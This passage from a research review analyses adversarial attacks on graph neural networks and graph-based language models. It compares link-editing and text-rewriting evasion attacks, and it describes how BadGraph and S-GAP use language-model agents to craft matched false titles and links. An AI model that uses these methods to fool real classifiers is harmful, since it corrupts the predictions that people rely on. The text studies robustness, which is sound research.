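Many models process text and links in separate components, much as a model might process the images and sound of a video. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* that such a model comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest and leaves the others under-trained. They test this "greedy learner hypothesis" but do not prove it.

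Wu and colleagues used networks with one branch for each input and connections that let the branches share information. To measure how much each branch relied on the other input, they replaced the shared information with its average and recorded the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth data, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth data, while the depth branch lost only 1% without the colour video.

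In a control experiment, both branches received the same input, and training favoured neither branch on average over many runs. When the inputs differed, training consistently favoured one of them, so the inputs themselves must matter. But inputs can differ both in how informative they are and in how fast a network learns from them, and this comparison can't separate the two.

Wu and colleagues ran a better test, changing the speed of learning while keeping the data the same. Their training method speeds up learning from whichever input the model is learning from more slowly. They tried it on pairs of digit images, one in grey and one whose colour predicted the digit in training but hardly at all in testing. Ordinary training scored 45% and the new method 91%, while a network given only the grey image scored 99%. The gains on natural data were small, from 90.1% to 91.4% for 3D objects and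 from 79.8% to 80.2% for gestures. On both tasks, ordinary training with two inputs had already beaten the best single input. Greedy learning can therefore do almost no harm on ordinary data but great harm when the favoured cue stops working.

### What this suggests for text and links

None of these proofs or experiments used text-attributed graphs, so applying their results to text and links is an inference. The proofs cover linear or simple networks on artificial data, and most of the experiments used images or video.

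In a homophilous graph, message passing turns the links into a cue that a linear layer can use. Suppose a paper has four neighbours, 80% of its links stay within its field, and each paper's text gives a noisy number that averages $y$. A neighbour's text then averages $0.6y$ ($0.8y - 0.2y$). How much the model uses the neighbours depends on how the GNN combines them. For a one-layer linear GNN, the table gives the share of the average score that comes from neighbours after one step of gradient descent from zero.

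| How the GNN combines a paper with its neighbours | Average cue from text | Average cue from neighbours | Neighbours' share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights, neighbours averaged | 1 | 0.6 | 26% |
| Separate weights, neighbours summed | 1 | 2.4 | 85% |
| One weight, paper and neighbours averaged together | 0.2 | 0.48 | 71% |

If a model has separate weights for a paper's own text and for its links, later training can change the links' share. Averaging over many neighbours cancels much of the noise in their texts, so the link cue may become more reliable than the paper's own text and gain weight. If the model has a single weight, the links' share stays at 71% throughout training, so theories about what a model learns first explain less of that model's reliance on links.

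The closest experiment on graphs is in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026). They trained GNNs to identify which of two small patterns of nodes a random graph contained. Each training graph also had an extra node whose colour revealed the answer, and the feature for that colour had the value 100 instead of 1. On test graphs without the extra node, four types of GNN scored between 51% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. This fits the idea that a large cue keeps a model from learning a harder one. But they report no comparison with a colour value of 1, so the result doesn't show how much the size of the cue mattered.

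Some language models are prompted with a node's text and a list of its links, without being trained on graphs. Theories about which cue a model learns first from a dataset can't apply to them, because they take no gradient steps on that dataset. If such a model relies on the text, the most likely reason is that it learned to find topics in prose during pretraining and had much less practice with lists of links.

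Most GraphLLMs that use graph tokens do train on graphs, but the language model can already read an abstract when this training begins, whereas the projector that produces the graph tokens starts untrained. If the text soon gives the right answer on most training papers, little gradient remains to improve the projector. This would explain why false links on PubMed had little effect on GraphGPT and TEA-GLM. It would also fit TEA-GLM's heavy use of graph tokens on Cora, where the text-only model did badly.

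The usual Cora setting has only 140 labelled papers and 1,433 word features, so even a linear model can usually fit every training label from the words alone. Text then looks like a perfect cue during training, so the proofs that need a nearly perfect cue may be relevant even though text is far from perfect on new papers.

On PubMed, though, the text may simply be more predictive than the links. To separate the two explanations, researchers could adapt Wu and colleagues' method by training the same GraphLLM on the same data while speeding up or slowing down learning from the graph tokens. If this changed how much the model relied on links, the order of learning would be part of the cause.

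## Does the source a model relies on predict which attack fools it?

If the source a model relies on predicts which attack fools it, the model should fail mainly when an attacker falsifies that source. Researchers can test this by altering either the text or the graph, leaving the other intact, and comparing how much each model's performance drops. Most of the attacks below are evasion attacks.

### The broad pattern

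Zhang and colleagues attacked 13 zero-shot models for the ZeroGAR benchmark. These models classify the nodes of a graph they haven't trained on. Four are GNN-based predictors, most of which compare a node's vector with a vector for each category's description. The other nine are GraphLLMs. Four of these are prompt-based, meaning they read the texts of a node and its neighbours in a written prompt, and five are token-based, meaning they receive graph tokens. The test graphs were Cora, CiteSeer, History and Child (two networks of books), WikiCS (a network of Wikipedia pages), and a network of Instagram users.

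The link attack works on one target node at a time. It uses a surrogate GNN to estimate how much adding or removing each possible link would increase the error, makes the most harmful change, and repeats this until the budget runs out. The budget is at most five links on Cora and at most 30 on Child and WikiCS, where nodes have many more links. In the text attack, the language model Qwen3.6-27B rewrites the texts of up to 40% of the test nodes. It is instructed to write a text of similar length that is as different as possible from the original and fits neither the node's own category nor its neighbours' categories.

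These are the average relative accuracy drops over all six graphs and three budgets:

| Type of model | Links changed | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-based predictors | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| Prompt-based GraphLLMs | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| Token-based GraphLLMs | 2.45% | 20.27% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the models make predictions. A GNN mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours, so false links feed directly into the result, while genuine neighbours dilute a false text. A GraphLLM usually receives the node's own text directly and can still use it when the neighbours are misleading. The results of a third attack fit this explanation. The attack adds new nodes with misleading texts and links them to existing nodes without changing the existing texts. It lowered the performance of the GNN-based predictors by 19.22%, but that of the prompt-based GraphLLMs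 by only 0.69%.

Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, found a similar pattern in models tested on the same kind of graph they were trained on. Their benchmark covers ten datasets and includes ordinary GNNs, GNNs built to resist attacks, and GraphLLMs. The link attack changes a number of links equal to 20% of those in the graph, and the text attack uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the text of 40% of the test nodes. They credit Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models*, with the first robustness tests of language models as predictors on text-attributed graphs.

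The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for a GCN that uses word features and for a Mistral-7B language model fine-tuned on prompts containing a node's text and up to six neighbours.

| Dataset | GCN, links changed | GCN, texts rewritten | Mistral, links changed | Mistral, texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.9 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| CiteSeer | 19.1 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 32.3 |
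| PubMed | 6.7 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 22.8 |
| WikiCS | 61.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 36.2 |
| History | 40.3 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 22.0 |

The GCN lost more from false links on every dataset, and the language model lost more from false texts. Lei and colleagues call this a trade-off between text robustness and structure robustness, because the models they tested tended to resist one attack and fail under the other.

The exceptions to the split between GNNs and GraphLLMs suggest that which attack fools a model depends on how it uses its inputs, not just on whether it contains a language model. LLaGA, which gets information about a node only through graph tokens, scored higher than GraphGPT on clean data, but its performance fell more with false links. It was comparatively stable when texts changed. GNNGuard, a GNN that ignores links between nodes with dissimilar features, was robust to false links but not to false texts.

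Changing the prompt can also change how much each attack hurts a model. Lei and colleagues normally showed Mistral the six neighbours with the most links. When they chose the neighbours at random instead, the loss on Cora from false links rose from 5.9 to 8.2 points, while the loss from false texts fell from 12.6 to 8.7. The losses moved in the same directions on CiteSeer and History, but on Instagram both grew. Several of these differences are no bigger than the variation between runs.

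The pattern is less useful for predicting the effects of poisoning attacks. The fine-tuned Mistral model resisted false links at test time, but its performance fell notably when the attack also changed the links it trained on. So a model that makes little use of links after normal training may still learn misleading patterns from a corrupted graph. When the attackers rewrote 80% of the training texts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CiteSeer fell by 25%, compared with 5–10% for most GNNs.

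### What the averages hide

False links caused the token-based GraphLLMs a small average loss of 2.45%, but the results varied widely between models. GraphGPT lost 15.07% and another model, GOFA, lost 13.94%, while the other three improved on average, which lowered the overall average loss.

Some of the improvements probably have little to do with robustness. LLaGA scored 14.8% on clean Cora, about what guessing among seven fields would give. On Instagram, which has two categories, its accuracy rose from 21.3% to 34.9% under the strongest link attack, still well below the 50% that guessing would give. OFA, a GNN-based predictor, scored 0.27% on clean Child. Models that fail on clean data have little accuracy to lose, which is why Lei and colleagues compared only models with similar clean accuracy.

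The relative accuracy drop also lets new right answers cancel new wrong ones. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 papers correctly, and an attack makes 15 of those answers wrong but turns 13 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy falls only from 60% to 58%, although the model has lost a quarter of its right answers. Zhang and colleagues report the share of lost right answers separately, as the attack success rate. These are the averages for each type of model:

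| Type of model | Links changed | Texts rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-based predictors | 25.1% | 13.4% |
| Prompt-based GraphLLMs | 26.4% | 39.6% |
| Token-based GraphLLMs | 19.5% | 26.8% |

By this measure, false links did about as much harm to prompt-based GraphLLMs as to GNNs. But the prompt-based models choose their words partly at random, so some of their answers would change even without an attack. On Instagram, the weakest of the link attacks turned 59% of Vicuna-7B's right answers into wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell by only two percentage points. Chance probably explains many of those changed answers. Running the models twice on the same clean graph would show how many answers change without an attack.

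Random changes should add a similar amount to both columns, so they can't easily explain why GraphLLMs lost more correct answers to the text attack than to the link attack. So the evidence that GraphLLMs are sensitive to rewritten texts is stronger than the evidence that they are immune to false links.

The choice of measure also matters for one of the benchmark's main findings, that stronger language models resist false links better but are hurt more by misleading text. Among the prompt-based models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gained slightly under the link attacks, and G1, a model trained to reason about graphs, lost 2.25%. Vicuna-7B, the weakest of the four on clean data, lost 13.06%. Under the text attacks, the first three lost 22–24% and Vicuna-7B lost 16.09%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models that understand text better also rely on it more, which makes them less vulnerable to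 false links but more vulnerable to misleading text.

But Vicuna-7B lost the largest share of its right answers under the text attacks, 48.5% compared with 35–39% for the other three. This may again be mostly chance, since its answers also changed the most under the link attacks. One weak model and three stronger ones are too few to show a general effect of model strength.

Lei and colleagues provide a more controlled comparison, because they fine-tuned four language models in the same way. They describe the differences between the models as modest, but on CiteSeer, WikiCS and History, the more accuracy a model lost to false texts, the less it lost to false links. On History, Ministral-8B lost 0.5 points to false links and 31.4 to false texts, while Mistral-7B lost 0.8 and 22.0. This hints at a trade-off even among similar models, though the differences in link losses are tiny, often well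 under one point. The results don't show that newer models are more text-dependent, since Qwen3-8B, the newest, was never the most text-dependent of the four on these datasets.

### Attacks designed on a different model

Both benchmarks design their link attacks on a GNN surrogate, then apply the same edits to every model. A GraphLLM may withstand these attacks because it relies little on links, or because it would take different link edits to fool a language model.

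Even a small difference between surrogate and target can weaken an attack considerably. Lei and colleagues tested a GCN whose features came from MiniLM, a small language model that turns text into vectors. Its accuracy on clean CiteSeer data was 75.8%. A link attack designed on a GCN with the same features lowered this to 47.1%, but one designed on a GCN with word features lowered it only to 61.3%. The target model and its reliance on links were the same in both cases, but the attack did about half as much damage when the surrogate used different features.

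GraphLLMs differ from a GCN much more than two GCNs with different features differ from each other. When Lei and colleagues gave the surrogate better features, the attack on Cora lowered LLaGA's accuracy by a further 2.3 points and the fine-tuned Mistral model's by 1.4. On PubMed and WikiCS, the Mistral model was more accurate under the new attack than under the original. These results are compatible with real resistance to false links, but the surrogate was still a GCN. Optimising the false links against the GraphLLM itself would be a stronger test.

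Attacks on text can fail to transfer too. TextFooler replaces individual words while trying to preserve the meaning. Lei and colleagues designed its edits for a GCN that used MiniLM features and then tried them on GCNs with other features:

| Features of the GCN under attack | Cora, clean | Cora, after TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 86.4% | 57.3% |
| RoBERTa, another language model | 87.8% | 87.4% |
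| Words | 86.0% | 85.3% |

Performance dropped much only for the GCN that shared its features with the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues also ran TextFooler on their 13 models, again designing the edits for MiniLM. The average relative drops were about 4% for GNN-based predictors, 2% for prompt-based GraphLLMs and 7% for token-based ones. The prompt-based models had the smallest drop here, although they had the largest when a language model rewrote whole texts and their reliance on text was the same in both attacks. TextFooler probably affected them less because they take the words directly as input and don't depend on the vectors it was designed to disturb.

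An attacker who can query the target model can do much more with small edits. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *TrustGLM*, tested three GraphLLMs with two methods, HLBB and TextHoaxer, that replace a few words with similar ones. Both methods repeatedly adjust the edits according to the model's answers, without access to its parameters or even its confidence. The table shows the accuracy before and after the attacks:

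| Model and dataset | Clean | HLBB | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 87.8% | 57.3% | 46.7% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 89.0% | 66.2% | 62.8% |
| GraphPrompter, Cora | 67.7% | 45.9% | 41.5% |
| GraphPrompter, PubMed | 94.4% | 77.7% | 72.2% |
| GraphTranslator, Cora | 24.5% | 18.6% | 20.6% |

LLaGA lost almost half of its accuracy on Cora, although Lei and colleagues had placed it among the models that rely on structure and hold up comparatively well against false texts. Both results can be true because LLaGA's graph tokens contain encoded text from the node and its neighbours. A model can therefore rely on graph tokens without relying on links, and an attacker can disturb the tokens by changing words.

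Zhang, Sheng and colleagues designed their link attacks on a surrogate such as a GCN, because querying a large language model repeatedly is expensive. They report that these attacks also reduced performance significantly. But comparing the damage from link and text attacks would make the text attacks look stronger, because they could adapt to each model. They also found that shuffling the list of possible categories in the prompt lowered accuracy substantially, so a GraphLLM can depend on cues other than the text and the links.

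A large loss of accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one. If false links ruin a model's predictions, the model must depend on links in some way, but if they do little harm, either the model doesn't need the links or the attacker chose the wrong ones.

### How many links equal one abstract?

The comparison between sources also depends on how much each attack was allowed to change. In ZeroGAR's first table, GNN-based predictors lost more than twice as much performance from changed links as from rewritten texts. But the text attack changed only 10%, 20% or 40% of the test nodes, while the link attack appears, from its description, to have edited the links of every test node.

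If every rewritten text caused an error on its own node and affected no other, the relative accuracy drop would be about equal to the share of rewritten nodes, which averages 23.3% over the three budgets. Accuracy fell by 21.19% for the prompt-based GraphLLMs, about nine tenths of this maximum, and by 8.28% for the GNN-based predictors, a little over a third. So for each node under attack, rewritten text may have harmed even the GNNs more than changed links, which reduced their accuracy by 18.37%. This estimate is rough because a rewritten text can also affect the predictions for neighbouring nodes.

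Comparing different models under the same attack avoids this problem, since they all face the same edits. The same rewritten texts harmed GraphLLMs more than GNNs, and that result holds however many link changes are treated as equal to one rewritten text. But saying that a GNN is more vulnerable to link changes than to text changes requires a common unit for measuring the two.

One possible unit is the amount of evidence that an edit falsifies. In the simplified Cora from the first section, swapping one link cut the odds for the correct field by a factor of 16, and rewriting the title cut them by a factor of 81. Factors multiply when edits are combined, so their logarithms provide a fair scale:

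$$\frac{\log 81}{\log 16} \approx 1.6$$

Rewriting one title is thus equivalent to swapping about 1.6 links. On real data, where nobody knows the best possible classifier, researchers could estimate this ratio with a strong reference model. They could then set the budgets for the two attacks so that each lowers the reference model's confidence in the right answer by the same amount. The ratio would vary with the dataset and the reference model, so it would be sensible to repeat the test with several reference models.

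### Measuring reliance before the attack

A GraphLLM's reliance on text can't explain why it failed under a text attack if that failure is the only evidence of the reliance. Lei and colleagues' reasoning is partly circular in this way when they attribute LLaGA's weakness against false links to its greater reliance on structure. Their trade-off has the same limitation because it compares one attack result with another.

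A model's design gives some evidence of which source it relies on, independent of any attack results. A GCN has to average a node with its neighbours, whereas a GraphLLM's prompt usually contains the node's own text. This difference justifies a prediction about the two types before any attack. Design is less useful for comparing models of the same type, because a model may ignore information it receives, as GraphGPT mostly ignored the links on PubMed.

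Lei and colleagues come closer to an independent test when they compare datasets, because they measure how useful the links are separately from the attack. On clean data, adding neighbours to the prompt substantially improved the accuracy of fine-tuned language models on Photo and Computer, two shopping networks, but hardly at all on PubMed. Link attacks also did more damage on the shopping networks. GPRGNN, a GNN that learns how much weight to give to nearer and more distant neighbours, lost 1.6 points on PubMed, 17.8 on Photo and 25.6 on Computer.

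The comparison has weaknesses, though. It shows how useful links are on each dataset but not how much each model uses them. The budget was a fixed share of the links, so graphs with more links per node received more edits per node. Based on the graph sizes Lei and colleagues list, this was about two changed links per node on Photo and less than half of one on PubMed. They also used a different link attack on the larger graphs. They describe the relationship in words and charts but don't report a correlation to show how well clean accuracy predicts the damage.

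Comparing individual models across studies gives mixed results. In the study of graph tokens by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, false links on PubMed hurt LLaGA far more than GraphGPT, which suggests that LLaGA should be more vulnerable to link attacks. LLaGA was more vulnerable in the benchmark by Lei and colleagues, but in ZeroGAR, GraphGPT lost 15.07% and LLaGA improved. The ZeroGAR result is weak evidence against the prediction because LLaGA performed poorly there even without an attack. That poor performance also shows that a measurement of reliance on one dataset may not apply to another dataset, or to a model with different training.

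To avoid circular reasoning, a study would measure each model's reliance on clean data and record a prediction of which attack will fool it before running any attacks. One good measure is how often the model follows the text when a real paper's text and links disagree. This requires no editing, so it doesn't resemble a weak version of the attack. Shuffling the texts or links of other papers would give a second measure.

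The researchers would then attack different papers, using edits designed on each target model and on a surrogate. They would measure all attack budgets in the same unit and repeat the clean runs to see how much the results vary by chance. Finally, they would correlate reliance on text with the loss from text attacks, and reliance on links with the loss from link attacks, and check whether clean accuracy predicts the losses equally well.

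The models would have to include several GNNs and several language models. Otherwise, differences between the two groups could produce a strong correlation even if reliance did not predict vulnerability within either group. As the previous section suggested, one GraphLLM could also be trained several times, varying how fast it learns from graph tokens. The resulting versions would share an architecture and a dataset but could differ in how much they use each source.

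Such a study should also include much larger language models. The prompt-based models in ZeroGAR and the language models that Lei and colleagues fine-tuned have only about seven or eight billion parameters, and the Qwen model that wrote ZeroGAR's false texts has 27 billion. A stronger GraphLLM might use a contradiction between an abstract and its neighbours to reject the false source, or it might follow a fluent false abstract even more consistently. Measuring how the model handles real contradictions before attacking it would give a prediction that the attack could test.

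## Do matched edits to text and links do more damage than separate edits?

The attacks in the previous section changed either the text or the links. Matched edits change both, so a model that compares the two sources finds no conflict. BadGraph, which Chen and colleagues demonstrated on the blind-separation paper, makes matched edits. They claim that the two edits together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone.

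### How BadGraph chooses its edits

BadGraph is an evasion attack in which the attacker can see the graph and its texts but knows nothing about the target model. The attacker uses a separate GNN to give every node a vector based on its text and its surroundings. For each target node, the attacker then retrieves the five nodes with the least similar vectors, so that a language model doesn't have to compare the target with every node.

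The language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments, then chooses the link edits. It reads the texts of the target and its neighbours, summarises what they have in common, and picks the neighbour most relevant to the target. The attacker deletes the link to that neighbour. The language model also picks the least related of the five candidates as the anchor node, and the attacker links the target to it. For the blind-separation paper, it chose the genetic-programming paper because the other candidates had some connection to optimisation.

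In a second request, the language model generates a keyword typical of the anchor's category. It then rewrites the target's title to include the keyword and fit that category, while keeping some of the original words. Each target requires two link edits, one new title and two requests to the language model, at an average cost of about $0.0009.

In these experiments, the title is the only text provided for each Cora or Arxiv paper, so changing it replaces all the text evidence. The same edit would probably have less effect on a model that also used the abstract.

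BadGraph's results depend more on the GNN that produces the shortlist than on the language model. With a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, BadGraph reduced one target model's accuracy on Cora from 86.0% to 39.9%. With a GCN, accuracy fell only to 54.1%. Using LLaMA-4 or Qwen-Plus instead of DeepSeek-V3 changed the target model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

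### The shortcut theory and the evidence for it

Chen and colleagues call their explanation the Cross-Modal Shortcut Theory. The false link and the new title both come from the anchor, so together they move the target's vector close to the anchor's, and the model gives the target the anchor's class. If $\Delta_A$ is the accuracy lost to the link edits alone and $\Delta_S$ the accuracy lost to the text edit alone, the theory states that

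$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} > \Delta_A + \Delta_S$$

They assert this inequality without deriving it from any property of the models, so it rests on their experiments. Those experiments measure accuracy, but not how often the wrong answer was the anchor's class or how close the target's vector came to the anchor's.

The table shows the accuracy that five GNNs lost on Cora, in percentage points. Their input features come from SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into vectors. GraphSAGE is the method of Hamilton and colleagues, R-GCN is designed to resist attacks, and GIN and TAGCN combine neighbours' features in other ways. In the last column, the text edit and the link edits use different anchors.

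| GNN | Text only | Links only | Sum of the two | Both, same anchor | Both, different anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 6.96 | 9.04 | 16.00 | 31.11 | 23.18 |
| R-GCN | 7.03 | 8.22 | 15.25 | 30.66 | 15.70 |
| GIN | 8.00 | 9.70 | 17.70 | 38.66 | 14.66 |
| TAGCN | 9.18 | 4.96 | 14.14 | 37.03 | 11.11 |
| GraphSAGE | 21.70 | 15.85 | 37.55 | 46.07 | 23.41 |

With a shared anchor, the joint loss is greater than the sum for all five models. Chen and colleagues also tested these GNNs with two other kinds of text features and on two other datasets, Arxiv and Products. In all 45 combinations, the joint loss is between 1.1 and 3.5 times the sum.

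BadGraph's link edits are not especially harmful by themselves. On R-GCN, GIN and TAGCN, random link changes with a similar budget did more damage. BadGraph's link edits seem to help the attack mostly when combined with the new title.

The results for language models are less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-7B were not trained on the graphs. They classified each node from a prompt that described its text and its surroundings up to two links away. The table gives their clean accuracy in per cent and their losses in percentage points.

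| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Text only | Links only | Sum of the two | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Cora | 71.85 | 46.30 | 4.82 | 51.12 | 54.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Arxiv | 64.60 | 20.30 | 9.05 | 29.35 | 41.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Products | 77.10 | 16.90 | 1.90 | 18.80 | 21.30 |
| Mistral-7B, Cora | 43.70 | 22.59 | 5.19 | 27.78 | 27.41 |
| Mistral-7B, Arxiv | 9.30 | 4.40 | 4.60 | 9.00 | 6.40 |
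| Mistral-7B, Products | 12.20 | 3.60 | −0.60 | 3.00 | 4.40 |

The inequality fails for Mistral-7B on Cora and Arxiv, but neither failure is strong evidence against it. The language models' accuracies on Cora are all multiples of 1/270, which suggests there were 270 target papers. The difference between 27.41 and 27.78 would then be a single paper. On Arxiv, Mistral-7B got only 9.3% right before the attack and the separate losses add up to 9.0 points, so the joint attack could have exceeded the sum only by making almost all of the model's correct answers wrong.

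The paper's headline figure, a performance drop of up to 76.3%, comes from DeepSeek-V3's results on Cora. Accuracy fell from 71.85% to 17.03%, a loss of 54.82 points, which is 76.3% of the original accuracy. For GNNs, Chen and colleagues instead report drops in percentage points. For example, the 52% drop they report on Arxiv is GIN's fall from 77.68% to 25.22%, which is a relative drop of 67.5%.

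The new titles alone lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on Cora by 46.30 points, or 84% of the total drop. So the total mostly reflects how much a language model depends on a title, and only a small part of it can come from matching the title to the links. Arxiv shows a joint effect more clearly, because the two edits together lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by over 12 points more than the sum of the separate drops.

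DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the edits in the main experiments, which might have made them unusually effective against DeepSeek-V3. But its accuracy on Cora fell about as far when other models wrote the edits, to 17.03% with LLaMA-4 and 19.25% with Qwen-Plus.

The test with different anchors is the most direct evidence that the match matters. In that test, the joint loss falls to about the sum of the separate losses for R-GCN and below that sum for GIN, TAGCN and GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE loses only 1.7 points more than it does to the text edit alone. Only the GCN still loses well over the sum, at 23.18 points compared with 16.00.

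Chen and colleagues don't say whether the two anchors always came from different classes. Cora has only seven classes, so two papers that are both unlike the target could easily share one. In those cases, the edits would still point to the same wrong class, and the test would understate how much matching matters.

### What a threshold can explain

Editing text and links together can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from each edit alone, even when the two edits affect the model's score independently. Accuracy changes only when the score crosses a threshold, and two edits may cross it together when neither does alone. A joint loss greater than the sum is therefore not enough to show that false text makes a false link more persuasive.

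Suppose a target node has two neighbours in its own class. All three texts score 1, and the model averages the scores of the target and its neighbours. It gives the right answer if the average is positive. An attacker can swap one neighbour for a node with a score of −1, or rewrite the target's text so that its score falls from 1 to −0.5.

| Edit | Calculation | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
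| None | (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 1.00 | Right |
| One neighbour swapped | (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 | 0.33 | Right |
| Text rewritten | (−0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 | 0.50 | Right |
| Both | (−0.5 + 1 − 1) / 3 | −0.17 | Wrong |

The swap lowers the average by 0.67 and the new text lowers it by 0.50. Together they lower it by 1.17, exactly the sum. But the model's answer becomes wrong only when both edits are made. If every target were like this one, neither edit alone would reduce accuracy, but the two together would reduce it from 100% to zero.

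A slightly negative score is enough for the wrong answer, so a large loss of accuracy isn't evidence that the target's vector ended up near the anchor's. The target's final average score is −0.17, still far from the swapped-in node's −1.

Real targets differ in how much evidence supports the right answer. Some change class after either edit, some after only one of them, and some only after both. The sum of the separate losses counts the targets in the first group twice. Suppose that adding a second edit never restores a right answer. Then

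$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} - (\Delta_A + \Delta_S) = N_{\text{pair}} - N_{\text{each}}$$

where $N_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of targets that change class only when the attacker makes both edits, and $N_{\text{each}}$ is the share that would change class after either edit alone. The inequality therefore holds whenever $N_{\text{pair}}$ is larger than $N_{\text{each}}$.

For the GCN with SBERT features on Cora, the difference is 15.11 points. Ignoring cases where an edit happened to correct a wrong answer, this means the model classified at least 15% of the targets correctly after each edit alone but not after both together. Testing text and links separately would miss this substantial weakness, whether or not the two edits reinforce each other.

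The formula also suggests that the inequality should fail when a model gets many answers right by a narrow margin, because either edit alone can overturn them and $N_{\text{each}}$ is large. The text edit alone overturned more than half of Mistral-7B's right answers on Cora, so the link edits had fewer left to affect. More accurate models with wider margins have more right answers that only a joint attack can overturn.

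Chen and colleagues also found that nodes with fewer links were easier to attack on Products, which fits this account. In the averaging model, swapping one of two neighbours lowers the score by 0.67, while swapping one of nine lowers it by 0.20.

### Why different anchors weaken the attack

With more than two classes, a threshold can also explain the test with different anchors. In the example, suppose the model averages the support for three classes, A (the correct one), B and C. The original texts give all their support to A, and a node from B or C gives all its support to its own class. The rewritten text gives 0.25 to A and 0.75 to B, so the difference is still −0.5.

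| Edits | Support for A | Support for B | Support for C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Link to B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | A |
| Text towards B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | A |
| Text towards B, link to B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | B |
| Text towards B, link to C | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 | A |

Both joint attacks take the same amount of support away from A. The matched edits give all of it to B, which then overtakes A, while the mismatched edits split it between B and C, so neither overtakes A. The model still adds the evidence from the text and the links, with no interaction between them.

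So the anchor test supports the practical claim that an attacker should aim both edits at the same class, but it doesn't show that a false title changes how the model processes a false link. The GCN's result is also compatible with this example. A leads by only 0.09 after the mismatched edits, so a target with slightly weaker support for A would change class even though the two edits supported different classes.

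Some models probably do have a real interaction. Suppose that a model gives each neighbour a weight that depends on how similar its text is to the target's. Let the weight be 1 minus half the difference between their scores, so that identical texts get a weight of 1 and opposite texts a weight of 0. The target's own text always has a weight of 1. With the same edits as before, the weighted averages are:

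| Edit | Plain average | Similarity-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One neighbour swapped | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Text rewritten | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Both | −0.17 | −0.50 |

Without the text edit, the false neighbour has no effect on this model, because that neighbour's text is the opposite of the target's. Once the attacker rewrites the target's text, the false neighbour gets a weight of 0.75 and the remaining real neighbour only 0.25. The link edit alone lowers the score by 0 and the text edit alone by 1.00, but together they lower it by 1.50, because the false text makes the false link count for more. Chen and colleagues suggest that something like this helped BadGraph fool a defence that reweights suspicious links.

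To tell a real interaction from a threshold effect, researchers could measure how much the text edit, the link edit, and both together reduce the margin, which is the score for the right class minus the highest score for any other class. They would have to use raw scores, because probabilities are limited to the range 0 to 1 and need not change additively. If the joint reduction equals the sum of the separate ones, the threshold explains the extra loss of accuracy. If it is larger than the sum for most targets, the edits reinforce each other.

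Even this test would need care with more than two classes, because the strongest wrong class can change from one edit to the next. Measuring the right class against the anchor's class as well would solve this problem and show whether the model moves towards the anchor's class, as the theory predicts.

### A shared plan for both edits

In *S-GAP*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks such as BadGraph still design text and links in separate stages with different criteria. The new text may then fail to explain the new link, and a GraphLLM may ignore a link that makes no sense. S-GAP instead starts with a short written plan for both edits, which states which part of the target's topic to keep and which foreign topic to introduce. For the blind-separation paper, the plan might keep signal separation as the problem and introduce genetic programming as the method.

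Three language-model agents develop the plan. The first proposes it, using the target's text, some of its neighbours and a few very dissimilar nodes. The second turns the plan into several combinations of text and link edits and measures how far each lowers a surrogate GNN's confidence in its original answer. The third reviews the results and either stops or gives written feedback for a better plan. S-GAP never queries the target model. An attack counts as a success if the target model predicts any wrong class.

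Li and colleagues tested S-GAP on LLaGA, TEA-GLM and the newer RGLM, three GraphLLMs that use graph tokens. In the main setting, the attacker could revise the target's text, within a similarity limit, and add or remove up to two of its links. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that each version of the attack made wrong.

| Model and dataset | Text only | Links only | Sum of the two | Both |
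|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaGA, Cora | 15.48% | 27.10% | 42.58% | 44.95% |
| RGLM, Cora | 16.81% | 15.34% | 32.15% | 49.16% |
| TEA-GLM, Cora | 41.71% | 8.29% | 50.00% | 50.73% |
| LLaGA, PubMed | 16.54% | 13.59% | 30.13% | 49.01% |
| RGLM, PubMed | 21.44% | 4.96% | 26.40% | 47.76% |
| TEA-GLM, PubMed | 38.62% | 0.67% | 39.29% | 56.89% |

The joint rate exceeds the sum of the separate rates in all six cases, but by only 0.73 points for TEA-GLM on Cora and 2.37 for LLaGA. In the other four, the difference is 17 to 21 points.

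On PubMed, TEA-GLM seemed almost immune to false links. In the study of graph tokens by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, corrupted links lowered its score by less than half a point. In the joint-attack experiments, link edits alone changed 0.67% of its right answers, yet the joint attack succeeded 18 percentage points more often than the text attack. TEA-GLM may follow the text when it is clear and use the links only when the text is ambiguous. A test that corrupts the links but leaves the text intact would not reveal this.

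The difference might also come from the text. S-GAP revises its plan based on how the edits score on the surrogate, so the joint attack and the text-only attack may have produced different texts. Testing the joint attack's text with the original links would show how much the link edits contributed.

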